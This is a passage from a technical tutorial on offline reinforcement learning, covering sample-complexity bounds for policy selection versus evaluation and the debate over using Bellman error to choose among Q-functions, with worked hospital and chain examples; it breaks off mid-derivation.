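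For incomplete coverage, the same paper offers a variant that stops counting rewards at the first state-action pair outside the data. If rewards are never negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value. Adding the largest possible reward for the missing part gives an upper bound. For the hospital whose doctors never discharged a patient who was worse, this reasoning gives a range of 0.6 to 1.1 for policy A, 0.8 to 1.0 for policy B and exactly 0.9 for policy C. Selecting by the lower bound picks C, whereas FQE picked A, but it would also pass over an excellent policy whose treatments the doctors had never tried.

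## Why choosing the best policy can be as hard as measuring it

All the methods in the previous section measure the candidates in order to choose between them. Since a selector doesn't need exact values, one might expect it to need less data than OPE.

For problems with a single decision, this is often true. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, study recommender systems, where a company wants to know whether a new policy $\pi_t$ is better than the policy $\pi_p$ it already runs. If one log serves to estimate both values, the variance of the estimated difference is

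$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J(\pi_t)) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat J(\pi_p)) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat J(\pi_t), \hat J(\pi_p)).$$

Suppose the logging system chose between two items at random with equal probability for every user, each item gets a click half the time, and the two policies recommend the same item to 90 per cent of users. The importance sampling estimate of either policy's value then has a variance of 0.75 per logged user. The estimated difference between the values has a variance of only 0.2, because users for whom the policies agree contribute zero to it. Estimating the difference as precisely as a single value therefore takes just over a quarter of the data.

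With several decisions in a row, comparing policies is less certain to take less data than measuring each one, because the policies' earlier actions affect which states they meet later. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that may collect its own data, which is easier than working from a fixed log. In its example, two policies act alike except in two rare states, which an episode enters with probability at most $3\varepsilon$. One policy acts correctly in the first rare state and the other in the second. A learner that can visit these states on purpose soon finds out what each action earns there. But the better policy is the one that acts correctly in the more common of the two states, and identifying that state takes at least about $1/\varepsilon$ episodes. Measuring each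 policy separately would take about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 episodes against 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Comparison still takes far fewer episodes here, but the learner can't rely only on data from the states where the policies differ.

In a 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues study the sample efficiency of offline policy selection with a fixed log and no further assumptions. They give two reductions, one that turns an OPE method into a selector and one that turns a selector into an OPE method.

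### From evaluation to selection

As the previous section noted, picking the highest estimate loses at most $\varepsilon$ if every estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true value. To turn a sound OPE method into a sound selector, we therefore run it on each of the $|\Pi|$ candidates with accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ and failure probability $\delta/|\Pi|$. The chance that any of the estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is then at most $\delta$. If none is, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate and $\pi^\dagger$ the best candidate. Then

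$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi) &\ge \hat J(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon/2 \\
&\ge \hat J(\pi^\dagger) - \varepsilon/2 \\
&\ge J(\pi^\dagger) - \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

The selector is therefore $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound.

OPE typically needs a number of episodes proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. In that case, with the sepsis study's 96 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, lowering the failure probability of each evaluation to $\delta/96$ multiplies the data needed by about 2.5, and halving the error to $\varepsilon/2$ multiplies it by 4. Choosing among all 96 therefore takes at most about ten times as much data as evaluating one of them to accuracy $\varepsilon$.

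### From selection back to evaluation

In the worst case, a selector can't get by with far less data than OPE, even if it never estimates a value. Liu and colleagues prove this by showing that anyone who has a sound selector can use it to estimate a policy's value. Similarly, a pair of scales only shows which side is heavier, but you can use it to weigh an object by comparing the object with known weights.

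To measure a policy $\pi$ in a decision process $M$, we add a new starting state with two actions. Action $a_1$ pays a reward $r$ that we set ourselves, and ends the episode. Action $a_2$ pays nothing and leads to the start of $M$. The selector gets two candidates:

- $\pi_1$ takes $a_1$, so it is worth exactly $r$.
- $\pi_2$ takes $a_2$ and then follows $\pi$, so it is worth $J(\pi)$.

The modified problem needs no new data from the real environment. We put the invented first step in front of every logged episode and add as many invented episodes with $a_1$ as we like, since we know how they end. So all of the selector's information about $J(\pi)$ comes from the original log.

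Suppose the selector has accuracy $\varepsilon'$. If it returns $\pi_1$, $J(\pi)$ is at most $r + \varepsilon'$. If it returns $\pi_2$, $J(\pi)$ is at least $r - \varepsilon'$. When $r$ and $J(\pi)$ differ by less than $\varepsilon'$, either answer is acceptable. We can estimate $J(\pi)$ by bisection. We start with the interval of all possible returns, set $r$ to its midpoint and call the selector. We keep the lower half if the answer is $\pi_1$ and the upper half if it is $\pi_2$. We repeat this until the interval is no wider than $\varepsilon'$, then use its midpoint as the estimate.

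Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the target policy's true value is 0.62, and the selector has accuracy 0.1. The first call uses $r = 0.5$. The target policy $\pi_2$ is better by 0.12, so the selector must return it, and the interval becomes 0.5 to 1. The second call uses $r = 0.75$, which is better than the target by 0.13, so the selector must return $\pi_1$, and the interval becomes 0.5 to 0.75. The third call uses $r = 0.625$, which is within 0.1 of 0.62, so the selector may return either policy. It may also return either policy on the fourth call, so there are four possible results.

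| Third answer | Fourth answer | Final interval | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | $\pi_1$ | 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.531 | 0.089 |
| $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.026 |
| $\pi_2$ | $\pi_1$ | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.656 | 0.036 |
| $\pi_2$ | $\pi_2$ | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.719 | 0.099 |

In three of the four cases the true value lies outside the final interval, but the estimate is never off by more than 0.1. In general, the error is at most $1.5\varepsilon'$, here 0.15, because the true value can lie up to $\varepsilon'$ outside the interval and the midpoint is at most $\varepsilon'/2$ from either end. The procedure makes $\lceil \log_2(V_{\max}/\varepsilon') \rceil$ calls, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, which is four calls for $\varepsilon' = 0.1$. If each of the four answers is wrong with probability at most 0.0125, the whole procedure fails with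 probability at most 0.05.

All four calls use the same log. If evaluating a policy to accuracy 0.15 requires a million episodes, then a selector with accuracy 0.1 must also need about a million for at least one value of $r$, up to the small change in failure probability. Otherwise, the bisection would evaluate the policy to accuracy 0.15 with less data than OPE requires.

The extra first step comes from Wang, Foster and Kakade's *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020). They used it with a fixed reward of 0.5 to show that their lower bound for evaluation also applies to finding a near-optimal policy. Varying the reward gives a series of comparisons that together measure the policy's value.

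The construction is artificial, but a single call resembles a decision that institutions face. The hospital in the running example knows from its records that current practice is worth about 0.72. To decide whether to replace it with a new policy, the hospital has to judge whether the new policy is worth more than 0.72.

### A lower bound that grows exponentially

The second reduction turns problems that are hard for OPE into problems that are hard for selection. Liu and colleagues apply it to a construction that resembles a combination lock, from *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021). An episode has $H$ steps with $A$ actions each. At every step, one action, the right one, leads further along a chain of states, and all the others lead to a dead end with no reward. The right action is always the one the behaviour policy takes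 least often, so its probability is at most $1/A$. Only the right action at the end of the chain can earn a reward, which is 1 with a probability of either $1/2$ or $1/2 - 2\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. The target policy always takes the right action, so its value is one of these two probabilities.

The behaviour policy gets to the reward in at most one of $A^H$ episodes on average. All other episodes look the same whichever number is correct, so they are no help in deciding between the two. Distinguishing two such similar probabilities takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of the final reward, which means on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This is the bound for evaluation. In a selection problem of the same length, the choice between the known reward and the chain takes up one step, so the chain is one step shorter. Any $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound selector therefore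 needs at least about

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

With 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $4^{19}/0.01$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ episodes. A service that logs a million episodes a day would need about 75,000 years to collect them. For the two-step hospital, with two actions per step, the formula gives only 200 episodes.

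All methods, not just importance sampling, do badly in the chain because the log rarely contains the one reward that matters. Using a bigger network, a different estimator or a selector based on Bellman errors cannot supply that reward.

Better logging does not remove the problem either. Xiao and colleagues prove similar bounds for the related task of learning a near-optimal policy from a log. When the environment is unknown, logging actions chosen uniformly at random is the best option in the worst case. Even if the behaviour policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal, getting within $\varepsilon$ can take exponentially many episodes. The bounds also hold when every action has a predictable result, so random transitions are not the cause.

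### What the worst case leaves open

The theorem implies that hard selection problems exist for any behaviour policy, but not that every selection problem is hard. In the chain, one wrong action ruins the whole episode. But in problems where a later action can make up for a mistake, or where several actions lead to similar states, an ordinary log may contain plenty of useful data even when episodes are long.

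Selection can also be much easier than evaluation in the same environment. Liu and colleagues give the extreme case in which all candidates have the same value, so even a random choice is sound. Two policies might, for example, both follow the chain to its end and differ only in what they would do in the dead ends, which they never enter. Choosing between them requires no data, even though estimating their common value would require an enormous log.

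The lower bound compares the target policy with an alternative whose value is known. The alternative's estimate therefore has no error that could cancel the error in the target's estimate. Real candidates often come from one algorithm with slightly different settings and may agree in most states. The kind of saving that Jeunen and Ustimenko found for single decisions may then partly carry over, though the two reductions don't show how much.

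### Assumptions that avoid exponential growth

Restricting the environment, the data or the set of candidates can make the problem easier. A short horizon is enough, and so is a small number of states, because the long chain that makes the problem hard needs a separate state for each step. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound for learning a policy has the exponent $\min(S-1, H)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ is the horizon. With 4 actions, 6 states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is on the order of $4^5/0.01$, about 100,000 episodes, and longer episodes do not increase it.

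Most of the theory instead assumes that the data has good enough coverage. The simplest version requires the behaviour policy to visit every state-action pair with at least some probability $d_m$. According to results that Xiao and colleagues review, on the order of $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes are then enough to learn a near-optimal policy when the states can be listed in a table. If $d_m$ stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies this number by eight but roughly squares $A^{H-1}$. The chain violates the assumption because $d_m$ is at most $A^{-H}$ there.

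A weaker version limits the concentrability coefficient $C$ of a policy, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that how one uses the estimates determines which policies need a small $C$. If one picks the policy with the highest estimate, the error bound depends on the largest $C$ in the set, because a single large overestimate can lead one to choose a bad policy. If one picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, the error bound depends only on the $C$ of the best candidate.

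Suppose policy 1 has an estimated value of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05, and policy 2 has 0.95 with a margin of 0.40. Policy 2 has the higher estimate, but its true value could be as low as 0.55. A cautious rule picks the policy with the highest lower bound, which is policy 1 (0.75 against 0.55). If the margins are correct, this rule loses at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. That gap is at most 0.10 if policy 1 is the best, but up to 0.80 if policy 2 is. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that, for single decisions, the cautious rule does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whether or not that policy is the best.

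Caution doesn't avoid the exponential bound, though. If the logged data never reaches the end of the chain, a cautious selector chooses a known reward of 0.3 even if the chain is worth 0.5.

When there are too many states for a table, coverage is not enough without assumptions about the function class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a lower bound for both evaluation and learning that holds even when $C$ is small. One can also make assumptions about the candidates. Selectors based on Bellman error, for example, require both coverage and at least one candidate Q-function that nearly satisfies the Bellman optimality equation.

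### Whether a clear winner helps

If the best candidate beats all others by more than some gap $\Delta$, estimates within $\Delta/2$ of the true values are enough to identify it, so $1/\Delta^2$ replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the bound. A wide gap reduces the number of useful observations needed, but it doesn't make them more common in the log. Suppose one candidate follows a chain of 19 steps, with four possible actions at each, to a final reward that is either always 0 or always 1, and the alternative has value 0.5. The gap is 0.5, and one observation of the final reward would identify the better policy, but a behaviour policy that acts at random reaches that reward only about once in 275 billion episodes.

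Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar pattern for learning a policy offline. Their gap is between actions rather than candidates. It is the smallest difference in $Q^*$, in any state, between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. Without a gap, the number of episodes needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. With one, it grows as $1/(\varepsilon \cdot \text{gap})$ if the data cover an optimal policy (finite $C$). If the behaviour policy also has probability at least $P$ of visiting each state-action pair that an optimal policy uses, the number grows as $1/\text{gap}^2$, and the algorithm finds an exactly optimal policy. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.2, these three factors are 10,000, 500 and 25.

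But each bound also contains a coverage factor, which is $C$ in the first two and $1/P$ in the third. The corresponding lower bounds contain the same factors, so no algorithm can remove them in general. In a chain of $H$ steps with uniformly random logging, both $C$ and $1/P$ equal $A^H$.

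## What a small Bellman error says about a policy

Selection by Bellman error means deploying the greedy policy of the candidate $q$ with the lowest $\mathcal{E}(q)$, the mean squared Bellman error under the optimality operator. It relies on assumptions about the data and the candidates, but it doesn't require estimating any policy's return.

*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) motivates this score by comparison with supervised learning. If we knew $Q^*$ for the logged states and actions, we could score each candidate by its mean squared distance from $Q^*$, as we would score a regression on held-out labels. We don't know $Q^*$, but it is the only function that equals its own Bellman backup at every state and action, so we can use the distance between a candidate and its backup instead.

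In the hospital example, $Q^A$ is 0.25 below its backup for the mild drug and 0.1 below it for the strong drug, and matches it exactly at the second decision. The two drugs are equally common in the log, so the squared gaps average 0.036 at the first decision and 0.018 over both decisions. Here and in the rest of this section, we treat the Bellman error as known exactly, although in practice estimating it requires a further regression.

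### Value error, fixed-policy error and training loss

Value error is the distance between a Q-function $q$ and the true one, here $Q^*$. It can differ from the Bellman error because the prediction and its backup both depend on $q$, so their errors can cancel. Suppose a Q-function for the hospital is 0.2 too high for every state and action. At the first decision, the prediction and its backup are both 0.2 too high, so the Bellman error is zero. At the second, the backup contains only the reward, so the Bellman error is 0.2.

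The Bellman error of $Q^\pi$ under $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ is zero however bad $\pi$ is, as with $Q^A$ and policy A. For this reason, Zitovsky and colleagues don't apply their method to actor-critic algorithms, which train the policy (the actor) separately from the Q-function (the critic). The critic's values may be exactly right for the actor even if the actor is arbitrarily poor. To use the method there, one would also have to check that the actor chooses the actions with the highest Q-values.

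A low training loss is no reason to expect a low Bellman error, because fitted Q-iteration, like FQE, compares each new function with the backup of the previous one rather than with its own. In the hospital example, one exact round starting from zero produces a function $q_1$ that contains just the immediate rewards and matches its training target exactly. But $q_1$ predicts 0.1 for the mild drug and 0 for the strong one, while its own backups are 0.85 and 0.9, and its mean squared Bellman error is 0.34. Xie and Jiang (2020) point out in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* that iterative methods such as fitted Q-iteration do not control the Bellman error, contrary to a common belief.

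### From Bellman error to lost return

To see what the score implies about a policy, take any Q-function $q$, its greedy policy $\pi_q$, and a policy $\pi$ to compare it with. Write $q(s_1,\pi)$ for the value that $q$ predicts at the starting state when $\pi$ chooses the action. The difference between this prediction and the true value of $\pi$ is the sum of the one-step errors along the way:

$$q(s_1,\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(q - \mathcal{T}^{\pi} q)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

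The equation holds because each backup is a reward plus the prediction for the next step. Predictions in neighbouring terms cancel, leaving only the first prediction and the rewards.

The greedy policy takes the action that $q$ rates highest, so $q(s_1,\pi_q) \ge q(s_1,\pi)$. Therefore

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_q) \le \big[J(\pi) - q(s_1,\pi)\big] + \big[q(s_1,\pi_q) - J(\pi_q)\big].$$

We can now replace each bracket by a sum of one-step errors. For the greedy policy, $\mathcal{T}^{\pi_q}q$ is the same as $\mathcal{T}q$. For $\pi$, $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}q$ is at most $\mathcal{T}q$, because an average over next actions cannot exceed the maximum. This gives the two-term bound that Xie and Jiang prove for discounted problems, here for a finite horizon:

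$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_q) \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(\mathcal{T}q - q)(s_h,a_h)\big] + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}\big[(q - \mathcal{T}q)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The first sum is large if $q$ is below its backup along the better policy's path, which can lead the greedy policy to choose different actions. The second is large if $q$ is above its backup along the greedy policy's own path. Errors in states that neither policy visits don't affect either sum.

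The errors are also signed, so they can cancel. In the hospital example, the greedy policy for $Q^A$ is policy C. If we also take C as the comparison policy, the first sum is 0.1 and the second is −0.1, so the bound is zero, which is the true loss.

A selector cannot compute these sums directly, because it knows neither the optimal policy nor how often each policy would visit each state. It has only the average over the log. Let $e_h$ be the mean squared Bellman error at step $h$ in the log, and suppose that both policies have a concentrability coefficient of at most $C$. The squared error then averages at most $Ce_h$ along either policy, so the error itself averages at most $\sqrt{Ce_h}$. Adding up the steps gives

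$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{C e_h} \;\le\; H\sqrt{\frac{C}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h} \;=\; H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(q)},$$

because the average of several square roots is at most the square root of the average. The same limit applies to both sums, which yields the result of Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_q) \le 2H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(q)}.$$

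The last step is to put in the selector. The candidate-set error $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates. A sound selector comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ of it, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ shrinks as data accumulate. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy loses at most

$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

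Here $C$ has to hold for an optimal policy as well as for the candidates.

For $H=20$, $C=4$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 80 times the square root of the mean squared Bellman error. Guaranteeing a return within 1 of the best, which can be as high as 20, requires a mean squared error of at most $1/6400$, or about 0.00016. The typical gap between the function and its backup can therefore be at most 0.0125, just over one per cent of the largest single reward. If the typical gap is 0.1, the bound only limits the loss to 8. At 0.25 the bound is 20, which any policy meets because returns lie between 0 and 20.

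The bound is often pessimistic because squaring the errors removes the signs that let the two sums cancel. For $Q^A$ in the hospital, $C$ is 2.46 and the bound is 0.84, although the greedy policy is optimal and so loses nothing. The bound is still tighter than one derived from the value error. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and no gap exceeds 0.001, the two-term bound limits the loss to $2 \times 0.001/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$. Bounding the distance from $Q^*$ first, and then the loss of the greedy policy, introduces a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the limit to 20.

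### When no candidate has a small error

More data does not reduce the candidate-set error. If the best candidate has a mean squared error of 0.0025, the bound in the 20-step example is 4 even with unlimited data. OPE has no such term, so with good enough data and a suitable estimator, it can find the best of several mediocre policies. The Bellman-error guarantee compares the chosen policy with an optimal one, so it can only be tight if the set contains a nearly optimal candidate.

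Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $100\,Q^*$. Multiplying every value by 100 does not change which action is best, so the greedy policy is still optimal, but the predictions no longer match the rewards. For any $c \ge 0$, the gap between $c\,Q^*$ and its backup is $(c-1)$ times the immediate reward, so for $100\,Q^*$ it is 99 times the reward. A function that predicts zero everywhere ($c = 0$) has the same mean squared Bellman error as $2\,Q^*$, although it contains no information about which action to take.

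A network that has barely begun training is close to this zero function. Suppose such a network predicts 0.01 for the mild drug and for every discharge, and 0 for everything else. Its greedy policy is policy A. The table compares this network with other Q-functions for the hospital.

| Q-function | Mean squared Bellman error | Value of its greedy policy |
|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| $Q^A$ | 0.018 | 0.9 |
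| Barely trained network | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| $q_1$, after one exact training round | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| $3\,Q^*$ | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| $100\,Q^*$ | 2,851 | 0.9 |

If only the last four are candidates, the selector returns the barely trained network, which has the worst policy of the four. More data would make this choice more likely. Adding $Q^*$ or $Q^A$ to the candidates solves the problem.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar on the Atari game Breakout. When the candidates came from the first 500,000 training steps of CQL, their Bellman-error selector tended to pick functions that had been trained for few steps. They suggest this probably happened because no candidate was close to optimal and the least-trained functions had small values, which made their errors small. The selector did better with candidates from the second 500,000 steps.

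Zitovsky and colleagues examined the condition in a toy environment with four state variables and two actions. They compared $Q^*$ with 29 functions trained on a small dataset using polynomial regressions, and called a candidate's error high if it exceeded that of the zero function. Among the high-error candidates, the one with the lowest error had a return of only 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953. When the set also included low-error candidates, the ones with the lowest errors all had returns very close to the optimum. The researchers calculated the errors using thousands of newly simulated episodes, so a lack of data can hardly explain the bad choice among the high-error candidates. In practice, there is little reason to trust a candidate's score if its error is no lower than the zero function's.

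The same problem appeared in their Atari experiments. They used DQN, a neural-network version of fitted Q-iteration, to train the usual shallow network and a deeper one, and saved a Q-function after each of 50 rounds. The deep networks reached low Bellman errors if training stopped early enough, but the shallow ones had large errors in every round. When the candidate set contained only shallow networks, the selector chose Q-functions much worse than the best shallow one.

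One remedy is to train better candidates. Zitovsky and colleagues looked for network designs that predicted Bellman backups well on held-out data, and used those designs for the Q-functions. On one Seaquest dataset, the standard design had a backup prediction error of 0.097 and its Q-function reached a return of 7,169. The deepest design had an error of 0.065 and a return of 22,573. Across these and two intermediate designs, lower error went with higher return. The researchers chose the best point to stop training each network by testing it in the game, so these returns show what the designs can achieve rather than what offline selection would deliver.

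### The dispute over Bellman error as a measure of quality

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argue that Bellman error is a poor replacement for value error and cannot be used to rank models. They evaluate one fixed policy, so their Bellman error uses $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ and their value error is the distance from $Q^\pi$. Zitovsky and colleagues cite this paper as an example of the belief they want to challenge. They don't respond to its arguments one by one, but the conditions they give for Bellman errors to work amount to a reply to each.

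The criticism begins with the cancellation of errors. Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for how far $q$ is above the true value. The gap between $q$ and its backup is then

$$\Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a function that is 1 too high everywhere has a gap of only 0.01. A function that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low is also off by 1 everywhere, but its average absolute gap is 1. A function that is 100 too high everywhere also has a gap of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the absolute gap averages 1 along the target policy, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. The range is this wide even with unlimited data from the target policy itself.

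Zitovsky and colleagues don't dispute this mathematics. They use the upper end of a similar range to prove that the value error is small if the Bellman error is small enough and the data cover every state and action. The range matters a great deal when two candidates have Bellman errors of 1 and 2, but much less when one has an error close to zero. For $\gamma=0.99$, if one function's largest gap is more than 199 times smaller than another's, its largest value error must be smaller too.

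A Q-function with a large value error can also produce a good policy. Adding 100 to $Q^*$ everywhere in a problem with no natural end gives a value error of 100 but leaves the greedy policy optimal. In this case, the two sums in the two-term bound cancel exactly. A bias that is the same for all actions is therefore harmless for selection.

A bias that favours some actions can make the greedy policy choose wrongly. For example, suppose the first decision is between two long treatment programmes, and the second programme is better by 0.5. One Q-function is 1 too high throughout the first programme and exact elsewhere. Its Bellman error is never more than 0.01, but its greedy policy chooses the wrong programme. Another Q-function is exact at the first decision but randomly 0.1 too high or too low at every later step. Its greedy policy chooses the right programme, but its typical Bellman error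 is about 0.14. A selector would therefore prefer the first Q-function, unless the set also contains a candidate with a much smaller error than either. The cancellation argument thus applies to policies as well as to values.

When data is missing, a function can have no Bellman error on the log and still predict the wrong values. Suppose all rewards are zero and the log contains only one transition, from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$. A function that predicts 100 for $s_0$ and $100/\gamma$ for $s_1$ has no Bellman error on this log, although both true values are zero. The mistake can't be detected because the log contains no transition from $s_1$. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such functions exist whenever the log lacks a state-action pair that the target policy can reach from the logged ones.

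The guarantee of Zitovsky and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every state-action pair appears in the log with some minimum probability. They give low data variety as one reason Bellman errors did badly in earlier studies, and they leave the case of weaker coverage to future work. They also note that many OPE guarantees need similar assumptions. That is a fair reply to the claim that OPE is always safer, but it doesn't help someone whose log has gaps.

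Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for expert policies that control simulated robots, and their results show how serious both problems can be. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) minimises the TD error by adjusting the predictions for both the current and the next state, whereas FQE adjusts only the prediction for the current state. The environments and target policies were deterministic, so the TD error equalled the Bellman error. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a fraction of the average true value. The noisy data came from the expert policy with many random disturbances.

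| Robot and data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert's own data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, expert's own data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest data | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, noisiest data | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid, BRM's Bellman error fell from 1.11 to 0.07 as the data became noisier, while its value error rose tenfold. Anyone choosing the smaller Bellman error would have chosen BRM every time, even though FQE was more accurate on every noisy dataset.

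Zitovsky and colleagues give two reasons for past failures besides poor coverage. The first is that researchers estimated the Bellman error badly, typically by using the TD error in environments with random transitions. This cannot explain the results in the table, because the transitions there were not random. The second is that all the candidates had Bellman errors that were too high, which may explain some of the results on the expert's own data. On such data for a third robot, Walker2d, BRM's Bellman error and value error were both below 0.01. On noisy data, however, a low Bellman error did not ensure a low value error, and poor coverage is the only one of the three reasons that fits.

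Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that Bellman error cannot rank models, and they think their findings explain the poor results that Paine and colleagues, and Tang and Wiens, had with TD errors in policy selection. This is a larger inference than their others, because their experiments compare value functions for a single policy, so a wrong ranking never leads to a worse policy. They also find that Bellman error and value error are strongly correlated on data from the target policy when all the functions come from the same algorithm. In policy selection, the candidates often come from one algorithm, but the logged data rarely comes from the policies being judged.

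Zitovsky and colleagues reply that selection doesn't need a correct ranking of all candidates. In their toy environment, the ranking by Bellman error was imperfect, but the candidates with the lowest errors had good policies. In two larger simulations, the candidates included Q-functions trained by minimising the TD error, much like BRM, and the selector still chose good policies in both. The data in those simulations came from completely random policies, which give much better coverage than a hospital or factory log.

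Later work supports the criticism for value estimation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduces it with the optimality operator in a simulated model of capital investment. The log held 2,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy, and value error was measured over all 4,795 feasible state-action pairs. The survey notes that its comparison concerns value estimation rather than control. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) also finds that ranking fitted value functions by a Bellman criterion on held-out data may not match ranking them by value error.

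Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, searched for policies either by minimising the Bellman error or by maximising the average value directly. Maximising the value worked much better. But someone with only a log would have to estimate that value by OPE, so the experiment does not show whether the Bellman error or an OPE estimate is the better guide offline.

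## Estimating Bellman error from data by regression

The previous section treated each candidate's Bellman error as known, but a selector has to estimate it from a log that contains only one next state for each action taken. The obvious estimate, the mean squared TD error, is too high in a stochastic environment, and by a different amount for each candidate.

### The double-sampling problem

For a candidate $q$ and a logged transition $(s,a,r,s')$, let $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$ be the sampled target. The backup $(\mathcal{T}q)(s,a)$ is the mean of $y$ over all possible rewards and next states. We can split the TD error into two parts:

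$$q(s,a) - y = \big[q(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}q)(s,a)\big] + \big[(\mathcal{T}q)(s,a) - y\big].$$

For a given state and action, the first bracket is a constant and the second averages zero. The cross term therefore vanishes when we square and average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q(s,a)-y)^2\big] = \mathcal{E}(q) + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a)\big].$$

The mean squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. More data does not remove this variance. Because the target depends on $q$, the variance differs between candidates and can change their ranking.

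Suppose state $s$ leads with equal probability to state A, which gives reward 1, or state B, which gives reward 0. The episode ends after that reward. There is one action and no discounting. Half of the logged transitions start in $s$, and a quarter each in A and B. The true values are 0.5 for $s$, 1 for A and 0 for B. A candidate that predicts these values exactly still has a squared TD error of 0.25 on every transition from $s$, because the target is either 1 or 0. Its error is zero on the other transitions, so its average squared TD error is 0.125. A second candidate predicts 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. It is wrong about A and B, but its targets from $s$ are closer together, and its squared TD error is only 0.0625 on every transition.

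| Values of $s$, A, B | Mean squared TD error | Mean squared Bellman error | Target variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (true) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 (wrong) | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |

A selector that uses the squared TD error picks the wrong values, because no other set of values for these three states has a lower mean squared TD error. The mistake can lead to a bad decision. Someone who trusted the wrong values would take a sure payment of 0.9 instead of going to A.

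The variance term is smaller for functions that predict similar values for all possible next states, and for functions that predict small values. Multiplying the true values by two thirds lowers the mean squared TD error from 0.125 to about 0.083, so selecting by this error is even more likely than selecting by the Bellman error to pick a barely trained network.

In a deterministic environment, an action in a given state always has the same reward and next state, so the target has no variance and the TD error equals the Bellman error. Zitovsky and colleagues expect the squared TD error on held-out data to work better there than their own regression method, because it doesn't rely on a regression that could go wrong. They also suggest it for environments with little noise when regression would be too slow.

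In a random environment, two independent next states for each logged state and action would be enough to estimate the squared Bellman error, by multiplying the two TD errors instead of squaring one. The difficulty is therefore called the double-sampling problem. With the true values in the example, the product from $s$ is 0.25 when both samples lead to the same state and −0.25 when they don't, so it averages zero, as it should. But a hospital can't collect the second sample, because it can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting condition.

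### An auxiliary function that cancels the noise

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning Near-Optimal Policies with Bellman-Residual Minimization Based Fitted Policy Iteration*, considered pairing each logged state with a similar one to obtain a second sample. They rejected the idea because someone would have to define "similar". Instead they introduced an auxiliary function $h$ that predicts the backup, and subtracted its squared error from that of the candidate. For the optimality operator, the estimate is

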